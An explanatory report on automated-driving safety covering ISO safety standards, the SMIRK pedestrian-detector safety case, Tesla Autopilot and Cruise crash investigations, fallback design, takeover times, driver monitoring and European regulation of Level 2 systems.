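*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* summarizes the SOTIF process from a draft of the standard. Engineers first judge the possible consequences of each hazard. If the risk is unacceptable, they look for conditions that could trigger the hazard and work out how the system would respond. They then test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, adding any they find to the known list. Whenever the remaining risk is too high, they change the function, for example by using a better sensor, lowering the top speed or shrinking the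 ODD, and repeat the analysis.

Under this approach, engineers revise an operating limit when they find a new trigger. The hard part is deciding when to stop searching for triggers, because that requires estimating the risk from scenarios nobody has found yet.

ISO 21448 covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse" but not deliberate attacks. Using a motorway function on a road with junctions is one example of such misuse, so a manufacturer that follows the standard has to analyse it even if the manual forbids it.

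ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for components that use AI. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard. According to *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 defines an AI system as any part of the vehicle that uses one or more AI models. The table gives the editions listed in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), with an example of what each covers in a pedestrian detector.

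| Document | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262:2018 | Malfunctions | The camera's cable works loose |
| ISO 21448:2022 | Hazards with nothing broken, including foreseeable misuse | Low sun hides a pedestrian from a working camera |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | AI models, their data and their development | The training images contain nobody in a wheelchair |

Some AI components need only two of the three standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates a battery's charge, because the system has no complex sensors. A pedestrian detector relies on such sensors, so ISO 21448 applies to it too.

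Abbaspour and colleagues write that, under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers should derive AI safety requirements from sources including the safety requirements for the AI system, a definition of the inputs it may receive, and weaknesses found during use. Defining the inputs turns an ODD written in words, such as "daytime", into a description of the images the detector must handle. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) emphasizes that ISO/PAS 8800 addresses how learned components behave when an input is unlike anything in their training data.

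ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify how low the error rate must be. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the document assumes somebody has already converted the tolerable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, which the paper argues nobody has done for Level 3 systems. The conversion is difficult because the formula for the allowed miss rate requires the frequency of each hazard and the driver's rate of failure, and carmakers rarely know either well.

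### The SMIRK safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in stated conditions. Carmakers seldom publish theirs. The Swedish research institute RISE and its industrial partners published a complete one in 2022 for the learned part of SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian-braking system described earlier. They deliberately chose a very narrow ODD:

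- a single-lane asphalt road through open country, with clear markings
- a speed of up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic
- at most one pedestrian, standing still or moving in a straight line at a steady speed below 15 km/h
- clear daytime weather, with the sun overhead and clean sensors

The pedestrian must also be upright, so SMIRK is not designed for someone sitting or lying in the road.

The team identified two hazards and rated how well a driver could control each. They rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can brake, which assumes the driver is still watching. They rated false braking as barely controllable because the driver cannot counteract it.

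By the stopping formula, a car at 70 km/h needs about 37 metres to stop, assuming a half-second delay. SMIRK brakes much earlier, at full power, once the radar predicts a collision within four seconds and the other components confirm a pedestrian. At 70 km/h, that pedestrian can be 78 metres away. On a real road, many of those pedestrians would stop at the kerb. The simulated ones never stop or turn, and the team's requirement on false braking covers only objects mistaken for pedestrians, so the tests could not measure how often braking this early would be unnecessary.

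Engineers who had not developed the detector tested it on 208,884 simulated images, with these results at the distances named in the requirements.

| Measure | Requirement | Detector alone | With the check for unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a miss, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images, within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
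| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone raised too many false detections, but with the check, SMIRK met all four requirements in the table as tested. For the last requirement, the team allowed up to 3% of sequences to contain two or more misses, and found that 2.3% did. The written specification allows only 1%, so SMIRK did not meet it.

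The team took the 93% target from an example in general guidance on machine-learning safety, rather than deriving it from a tolerable crash rate, and then confirmed that SMIRK could meet it. The results therefore show that SMIRK met its targets, but not how many crashes those targets would allow.

### What the check for unfamiliar inputs rejected

The check uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction is good for images similar to the training images and bad for unfamiliar ones. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, SMIRK rejects the detection and does not brake, leaving the driver in control.

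Within 80 metres, the check removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 misses, about nine for every false detection removed. On these per-image counts, the check is worth using only if the designer considers a false alarm at least nine times as bad as a miss. All the added misses were within 50 metres of the car, where there is least time to recover.

Of the 2,762 added misses, 2,546 were images of a construction worker, the only adult man in this test set. The three adults in the training images wore casual or business clothes, which may explain these misses. The check is meant to reject anything that does not resemble the training data, and it cannot distinguish an unfamiliar object from a person in unfamiliar clothes.

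This mattered less when the team tested the whole system. In 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, four of them with the construction worker, SMIRK braked every time and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the other two drives, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h. The formula gives a stopping distance of about 26 metres at that speed, so no detector could have prevented the collision. In the other, the car slowed from 40 to 11 km/h before impact.

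SMIRK did not brake in any of 13 drives towards cones, cubes and other simple shapes, or in 13 repeats with small random changes. But these 26 drives show only that the false-braking rate in such scenes is probably below about 12%.

The team concluded that the learned component is safe within its operational design domain. They warned against using SMIRK in a real vehicle, and had not systematically examined how the safety case would carry over to one. The simulated scenes contained only what the team added, so the detector encountered far fewer pedestrian-like objects than it would on a real road. They gave all the simulated pedestrians the same radar signature. They also left open how the safety argument would change in a car with several driver aids.

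Even this narrow ODD required 34 kinds of evidence and documentation. Adding night driving or a second pedestrian would require new data and tests, so a carmaker has a reason to claim a wider ODD than it has tested.

### Detecting that the car has left its limits

SMIRK's ODD excludes darkness and fog, but the final version of its check was not designed to recognise either. An early version examined the whole image and could pick up large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog. However, it was poor at rejecting simple shapes because the background masked the differences between a shape and a person. The team therefore limited the check to the area around each detection, which made it better at finding strange objects but meant it no longer tested the surroundings.

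A car that enforces its own ODD must be able to tell whether it is within those limits. Some are easy to check. The car can measure its speed, and satellite positioning with a map can show which road it is on, although the map may not show lanes closed that morning. The National Academies give the example of a system limited to freeways in daytime and good weather. Such a system would also need a camera to judge the light and detect fog. If a learned component makes these judgments, it will make errors, and the car may keep driving in conditions its designers excluded.

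Suppose a car drives 10,000 km, 100 of them in fog. Its fog detector picks up 95% of the foggy distance and falsely reports fog on 1% of the clear distance. The driving function then stays on for 5 km of fog and switches off for 99 km of clear weather. Thin fog is probably the easiest to miss, and it may still hide a pedestrian 60 metres away.

To train such a detector, the committee wants engineers to "surround" the ODD with examples of every way a car could leave it. Independent teams can help by collecting their own test examples. But, as with a novelty detector, nobody can check before deployment that the examples cover every important way conditions can vary. A team that trained its detector on fog, rain and snow would not know how it responds to smoke from a burning field unless somebody had thought to test it on smoke.

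An operational design domain (ODD) can reduce the number of situations in which a detector is likely to fail, but the car can leave the ODD without detecting that it has. Designers can leave a margin by setting limits tighter than the test results require and, where possible, can rely on limits the car can check without a learned component.

### Limits in the manual and limits in the software

Road type is one of those limits, but Tesla left it to drivers to observe. On 7 May 2016, a Model S on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, drove under the trailer of a lorry that had turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car's driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* gives two probable causes, the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which it attributes to overreliance on the automation.

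Tesla's manual had warned owners not to use Autopilot on roads with intersections like the site of a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, but nothing in the car enforced the warning. Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017) reports that the software allowed automated steering there at up to 90 mph. The car was travelling at 74 mph. The warning reflected a real weakness, since the NTSB found that the system was not designed to identify a lorry crossing its path and could not do so, according to the safety magazine ISHN.

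Tesla told reporters that Autopilot "significantly increases safety" and that it would keep reminding customers to stay attentive (Fortune, 2017). It also changed the software to warn drivers sooner when they took their hands off the wheel, with timing that took account of whether the road was a preferred one, according to ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*. Drivers could still use Autopilot on other roads.

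On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 drove under a lorry's trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the car's driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports 34 side roads and driveways along 5 miles of the highway. The owner's manual restricted Autopilot to limited-access highways without cross traffic, but the software let drivers switch it on wherever the lane markings were adequate.

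The driver set the cruise control to 69 mph in a 55 mph zone, then switched on automatic steering 9.9 seconds before the crash. The car detected no steering force from his hands during the last 7.7 seconds. At that speed, the first reminder to hold the wheel would have come after about 25 seconds, or 770 metres. Neither he nor the car braked. Tesla said that its collision warning and automatic emergency braking were not designed for crossing traffic.

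The NTSB again blamed the car driver's overreliance on the automation, along with the lorry driver's failure to give way. It inferred the overreliance from the absence of any steering or braking. The automation had been steering for only ten seconds, too short a time for the gradual loss of attention that develops over a long drive. But the car's driver had owned it since December and took this route to work every day, so he could have come to rely on the automation during earlier trips.

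After the Williston crash, the board asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions for which they were designed. The other five responded acceptably, but Tesla sent no official response. Tesla told investigators in another case that ODD limits do not apply at Level 2, "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". This position follows from Level 2's division of labour, but it relies on the driver to notice both when the system is outside its limits and when it fails, and automation bias makes drivers less likely to notice either.

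Enforcing the limit was technically possible, since the NTSB wrote in 2020 that Level 2 systems could already determine the type of road and whether it was suitable. The board had also asked NHTSA to develop a way of verifying that manufacturers build in such limits. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to do so and would use its powers over defects if a problem emerged. The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) still listed operational design domain (ODD) risks among eight basic safety issues.

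In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's checks on the driver, including extra checks away from controlled-access highways. The recall did not confine the system to those highways. In March 2026 there were still no federal performance standards for Level 2 systems, though the NTSB had requested them.

Enforced limits on road type would have kept Autopilot off at Williston and Delray Beach, although a driver steering without it might still have hit a lorry that failed to give way. They would not have kept BlueCruise off before its two crashes, because both cars were on interstates, the kind of road Ford designed the system for. Such limits do not address speed, roadworks or a driver who has stopped watching.

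## What the car should do when the detector fails or reaches its limits

Low sun can blind the camera that a car uses for emergency braking, and a driver who is watching the road may never notice that the braking function has stopped working. If the car is using the same camera to steer round a motorway bend, the driver may have about a second to take the wheel. A fallback is what the car or the driver does when a function fails or leaves its operating limits. For each fallback, the table gives a condition under which it leaves people no worse off and a case in which it fails.

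| Fallback | No worse off if | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off silently | The driver is doing all the driving and does not count on the function | The function was steering, and the car drifts out of its lane |
| Switch off with notice | The driver notices, understands and has time to act | The notice comes a second before the impact |
| Reduce speed or function | Traffic behind can adjust, and the driver knows what still works | The steering stops but cruise control holds the speed |
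| Ask the driver to take over | The car can drive safely until she has control | She is asleep, or the hazard arrives first |
| Stop in lane | Approaching drivers can see the car and stop | The car stops at night on a fast motorway |
| Pull over | The car can establish that its path is clear | Somebody is lying under the car |

### Switching off

When automatic emergency braking switches off, a driver who has not come to rely on it is in the same position as one whose car never had it, because she was already steering, braking and watching the road. A warning light is still worthwhile so that a driver who does rely on the system can leave a longer gap to the car ahead.

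When a steering function switches off, nobody may be steering. Suppose the car has a margin m on each side of its lane and goes straight on in a bend of radius R at speed v. It reaches the lane marking after about

t = √(2Rm) / v.

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres on each side. If it goes straight in a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres at 130 km/h, it reaches the line after 42 metres, or 1.2 seconds. A driver who is holding the wheel and paying attention can correct that, but one looking at her phone probably can't.

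Switching off only part of the system can also be dangerous. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 55 crashes in which Tesla drivers seem to have cancelled Autopilot's steering without realising it when they turned the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on. Forty-three of the crashes happened less than five seconds later. Feeling the car slow down might have alerted the drivers to the change, but it held its speed.

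A notice is useful only if it comes early enough for the driver to act. NHTSA found that in an earlier set of Autopilot crashes at scenes where emergency crews were working, the system gave up control on average less than one second before the first impact. In the crashes with video, the scene had been visible for an average of eight seconds.

### Slowing down and stopping in lane

If fog shortens the distance at which a detector finds obstacles, the car can slow to a speed from which it can still stop. This keeps the function working and gives the driver more time. Slowing gently has little effect on the driver behind. If she takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard, slowing from 130 to 100 km/h shortens the gap between the cars by about 12.5 metres. But the car must first detect that the detector's range has shrunk.

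Stopping in lane requires no decision about where to go, so designers of simple safety layers often choose it. It is usually harmless on an empty side street, but on a motorway a driver approaching at 130 km/h needs about 147 metres to stop, assuming the same reaction time and hard braking at 7 m/s². Both BlueCruise cars in the 2024 crashes hit vehicles standing in a lane at night, so a car that stops in lane becomes a hazard that other cars' detectors may miss.

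### From the alert to stable control

A takeover request is an alert for the driver to resume control. *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021) reviews experiments on how to design one. In one experiment, a request that combined sound, an image and vibration worked best, and an image alone worked worst. In another, traffic around the car made drivers take over more slowly and less well.

In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Designers also have to allow for slower drivers, and a driver who has started to steer may not yet know what is around her. The first four rows of the table come from a simulator experiment reported in 2016 by accident researchers working for German insurers. The drivers were absorbed in another task when the car asked them to take over, and the rows show roughly when 90% of them had completed each step. The last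 row comes from a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat's team at the University of Leeds.

| Step | Time after the request | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the road | 3 to 4 s | 108 to 144 m |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6 to 7 s | 217 to 253 m |
| Automation switched off | 7 to 8 s | 253 to 289 m |
| First look at the mirror and speedometer | 12 to 15 s | 433 to 542 m |
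| Steering settled | 35 to 40 s after taking control | 1.3 to 1.4 km |

Some of these drivers drove for at least four or five seconds without checking whether a car was beside them. The rows come from different experiments, and drivers react faster when they see an emergency, so the table is a guide for planning, not a prediction for any one driver.

UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping on motorways, generally requires the car to wait at least 10 seconds after asking the driver to take over before it begins to stop by itself. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in that time. It can give that much notice before the motorway ends because it has a map, but if its detector first finds an obstacle at 150 metres, the car has to handle the obstacle itself. A takeover request is therefore a reasonable fallback for limits the car can foresee, but a poor one for sudden failures.

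### Silent failures

In a silent failure, the system does not detect that anything is wrong, so it gives no warning or takeover request, and the driver has to catch the failure herself.

NHTSA examined 109 crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit something in its path. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those, at least ten seconds before. In a partly overlapping group of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked only in the last second. Many of the drivers who crashed therefore had enough time to act, but we cannot tell from these figures how often drivers miss a silent failure, because they leave out everyone who braked in time.

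Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested whether a display on the windscreen could help. Forty-eight drivers sat in a moving simulator while a car drove itself through a town. Each driver had one of four displays, by day or by night:

- no display
- coloured boxes around the objects that the car had detected
- a green line showing the path that the car planned to take
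- both the boxes and the line

Each driver went through six failures that triggered no alarm. In three, the hazard was in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three, the hazard was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle. Drivers could spot the failure on the display, because the hazard had no box around it or the green line ran straight into it.

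Drivers took over in about 85% of the 218 events that the results cover, with an average of 1.1 seconds to spare. A car at 50 km/h travels about 15 metres in that time, and a hard stop takes 14 metres. Drivers had about 0.6 seconds less at night than by day.

Drivers who saw only the boxes reported better awareness of the situation than drivers who saw no display or who saw both the boxes and the line. The line, with or without boxes, raised trust in the car. None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. The case for the displays rests on an indirect link. They were associated with higher awareness, which was associated with more takeovers.

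That link is weak evidence. Drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had reacted in time, so success may have raised their ratings, rather than awareness leading to success. With 12 drivers per display, the study had only a 43% chance of finding a medium-sized effect. Awareness at night is also lower than by day in the paper's results but higher in its discussion. The drivers had practised a silent failure beforehand and then met six more, so they had good reason to look for missing boxes, unlike an owner used to correct ones.

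The rise in trust is itself a concern, because these drivers' car kept failing. A display can also make people check the road less, even as it informs them. In Pandey's own experiment, people played a game in a simulated Level 4 car, and some received vibrations that described the traffic. Those who received them answered more questions about the road correctly than the others but looked up less often. If the detector had missed a hazard, the vibrations would not have signalled it.

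### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran her over, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph, before it stopped again with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

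Cruise's lawyers hired the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct the crash. Exponent found that the software had wrongly identified the collision as an impact to the side of the car. The software was programmed to clear the lane after that kind of collision. The woman's feet and lower legs were in view of one of the car's cameras from the impact until the final stop, but the software did not recognise or track her. The car stopped the second time because its wheels were not turning as expected, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

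Pulling over is often better than blocking a lane, and it would have been sensible after a light scrape to the side. Here the decision to pull over relied on the car's classification of the collision, which was wrong. A fallback that moves the car needs reliable information about what is around and under it, which the car may lack when its perception has failed. If the car had stayed stopped, the woman would still have been pinned, but she would have been spared the injuries from being dragged.

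Cruise recalled 950 cars the next month and changed the software so that they would stay still after more kinds of collision. It estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Few test programmes would have included such a crash before the cars went on the road.

The investigations also found fault with how the company reported the crash. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, after the state's motor vehicle department said the company had misrepresented safety information. A review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over crash reports that left out the dragging. Regulators can't correct a dangerous fallback if companies tell them only about the first impact.

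### What driver monitoring can detect

Monitoring systems are designed to detect inattention before the driver or the car needs a fallback. A sensor in the steering column measures the force of the driver's hands on the wheel, and a touch sensor in the rim detects contact. A camera facing the driver can track her head and eyes and detect closed eyelids. If she looks away or lets go for too long, the car typically shows a message, then adds a sound, and may finally slow down or block her from using the driver-assistance system again.

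None of these sensors can detect whether the driver has understood what she sees. Even a perfect gaze camera would have classified the Gothenburg drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it as attentive. In eleven of the emergency-scene crashes, the Teslas recorded hands on the wheel beforehand, yet none of the drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

Monitoring is better at catching plain neglect, but its performance there is also in dispute. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that a US congressman asked NHTSA in September 2026 whether Tesla's monitoring works, after videos showed 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel. The videos don't show how often the system wakes or stops a sleeping driver, but they suggest that it can miss something a camera ought to detect.

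Drivers may also resist being watched. The Department for Transport review recommends rules to protect their data, particularly where it could raise their insurance premiums.

### The Tesla recall and its review

Before Tesla's recall of December 2023, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It found that drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's criteria for attention, and it called Tesla an outlier for combining weak driver monitoring with a system that drivers could use almost anywhere. It also criticised Autopilot for resisting the driver's steering and then switching its own steering off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. In the other cars NHTSA tested, lane centring paused when the driver steered and resumed afterwards.

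The remedy had five parts, as NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sets out:

- an optional setting in which turning the wheel cancels the cruise control as well as the steering, so that the car slows noticeably
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
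- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen in two models

The first part addresses the crashes in which the steering stopped while the speed control kept working. But it was not the default in cars already on the road, and drivers could turn it off again, even while driving.

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. Nine were collisions with something in the car's path, six followed a loss of grip, and five happened after the steering function was cancelled. NHTSA also tested a car with its cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the remedy.

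Twenty crashes in about four and a half months is fewer per month than in the year to August 2023, when NHTSA counted 216 of the same three types, or about 18 a month. However, the 20 come from a preliminary count that covers only cars with the remedy installed, and calculating a crash rate per mile from either figure would require knowing how far the cars drove on Autopilot. Tesla usually learns of a crash automatically only if it sets off the airbags or similar devices, and airbags go off in only about 18% of crashes reported to US police.

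By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). These figures show how quickly a carmaker can change a fallback by software, but they don't measure whether drivers now pay more attention.

### UN Regulation 171

Europe regulates these systems before they go on sale. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets rules for driver control assistance systems (DCAS), its term for Level 2 systems. It comes from UNECE, the United Nations commission in Geneva where Europe, Japan and others agree many of their vehicle rules. The regulation came into force in September 2024 and does not apply in the United States.

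The first version required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and added checks on where they look. Mütze (2024), in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, calls the checks an improvement but objects that they let a driver look away for up to five seconds, when he says two is considered safe. At 130 km/h, a car travels 181 metres in five seconds and 72 metres in two.

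UNECE members have since adopted a new series of amendments to the regulation, which lets a car skip the request to hold the wheel and lets it start a manoeuvre such as a lane change by itself (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2024). GlobalAutoRegs also describes a later proposal that covers how systems behave at their boundaries and when the driver does not respond, and defines the "highway-like" roads on which a car may skip the hands-on request.

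In 2026 UNECE's working party on automated vehicles adopted a further draft series of amendments. Norway welcomed its stronger driver monitoring but had reservations about the rest. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative said more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started by the car might bring these systems too close to automated driving. A car that seems to drive itself encourages its driver to behave like a passenger, but under the regulation the driver is still the fallback.

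### The objections and the replies

Mütze wrote for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group in Brussels that wants both extensions banned at Level 2 until scientists agree that they are safe. He objects to functions that take over ordinary driving for comfort, but not to a car that steers itself to a stop when its driver collapses.

He argues that regulators accept a weaker system at Level 2 because a human supervises it. They then need a camera to supervise the human, but the camera cannot tell whether the driver is concentrating. A system that failed often might keep the driver alert, but no regulator could require frequent failures. He also thinks it is unfair to hold Level 2 drivers responsible for manoeuvres they did not make, when Level 3 systems put the responsibility on the car.

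The first argument fits the evidence on automation bias well. The Level 3 alternative is weaker than it was in 2024 because BMW is withdrawing its system. The evidence against hands-off driving is mixed. The case against manoeuvres that the car starts is stronger in principle, but few studies have tested them.

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving Supervised for highways and city streets after 18 months of tests. "Proper use of this driver assistance system makes a positive contribution to road safety," it said, as quoted in CNA's *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe*. RDW added that the European version was not comparable to the American one, so American crashes are uncertain evidence about it. But RDW's statement covers only proper use, and ETSC's main concern is that drivers will not use the system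 properly. Popa reports that Tesla asked for the safety file to remain sealed, so outsiders can't easily check the tests.

ETSC replied that a committee meeting in private could now allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads across Europe on the basis of one national approval (*Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*). In September it asked the European Commission and member states to reject two speed functions. It claims that one of them, which lets the car exceed the speed limit by a set margin, is unlawful (*Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*, 2026).

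In November, RDW approved changes requested by Tesla that cut the margin above the speed limit from 50% to 10%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). In a 50 km/h zone, this lowers the car's maximum speed from 75 to 55 km/h. With a half-second delay and hard braking, the stopping distance falls from 41 metres to 24. A lower speed also gives an inattentive driver more time to recover from a silent failure, regardless of what the monitoring detects.

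ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, gave 15 December as a possible date for member states to vote on EU-wide approval.
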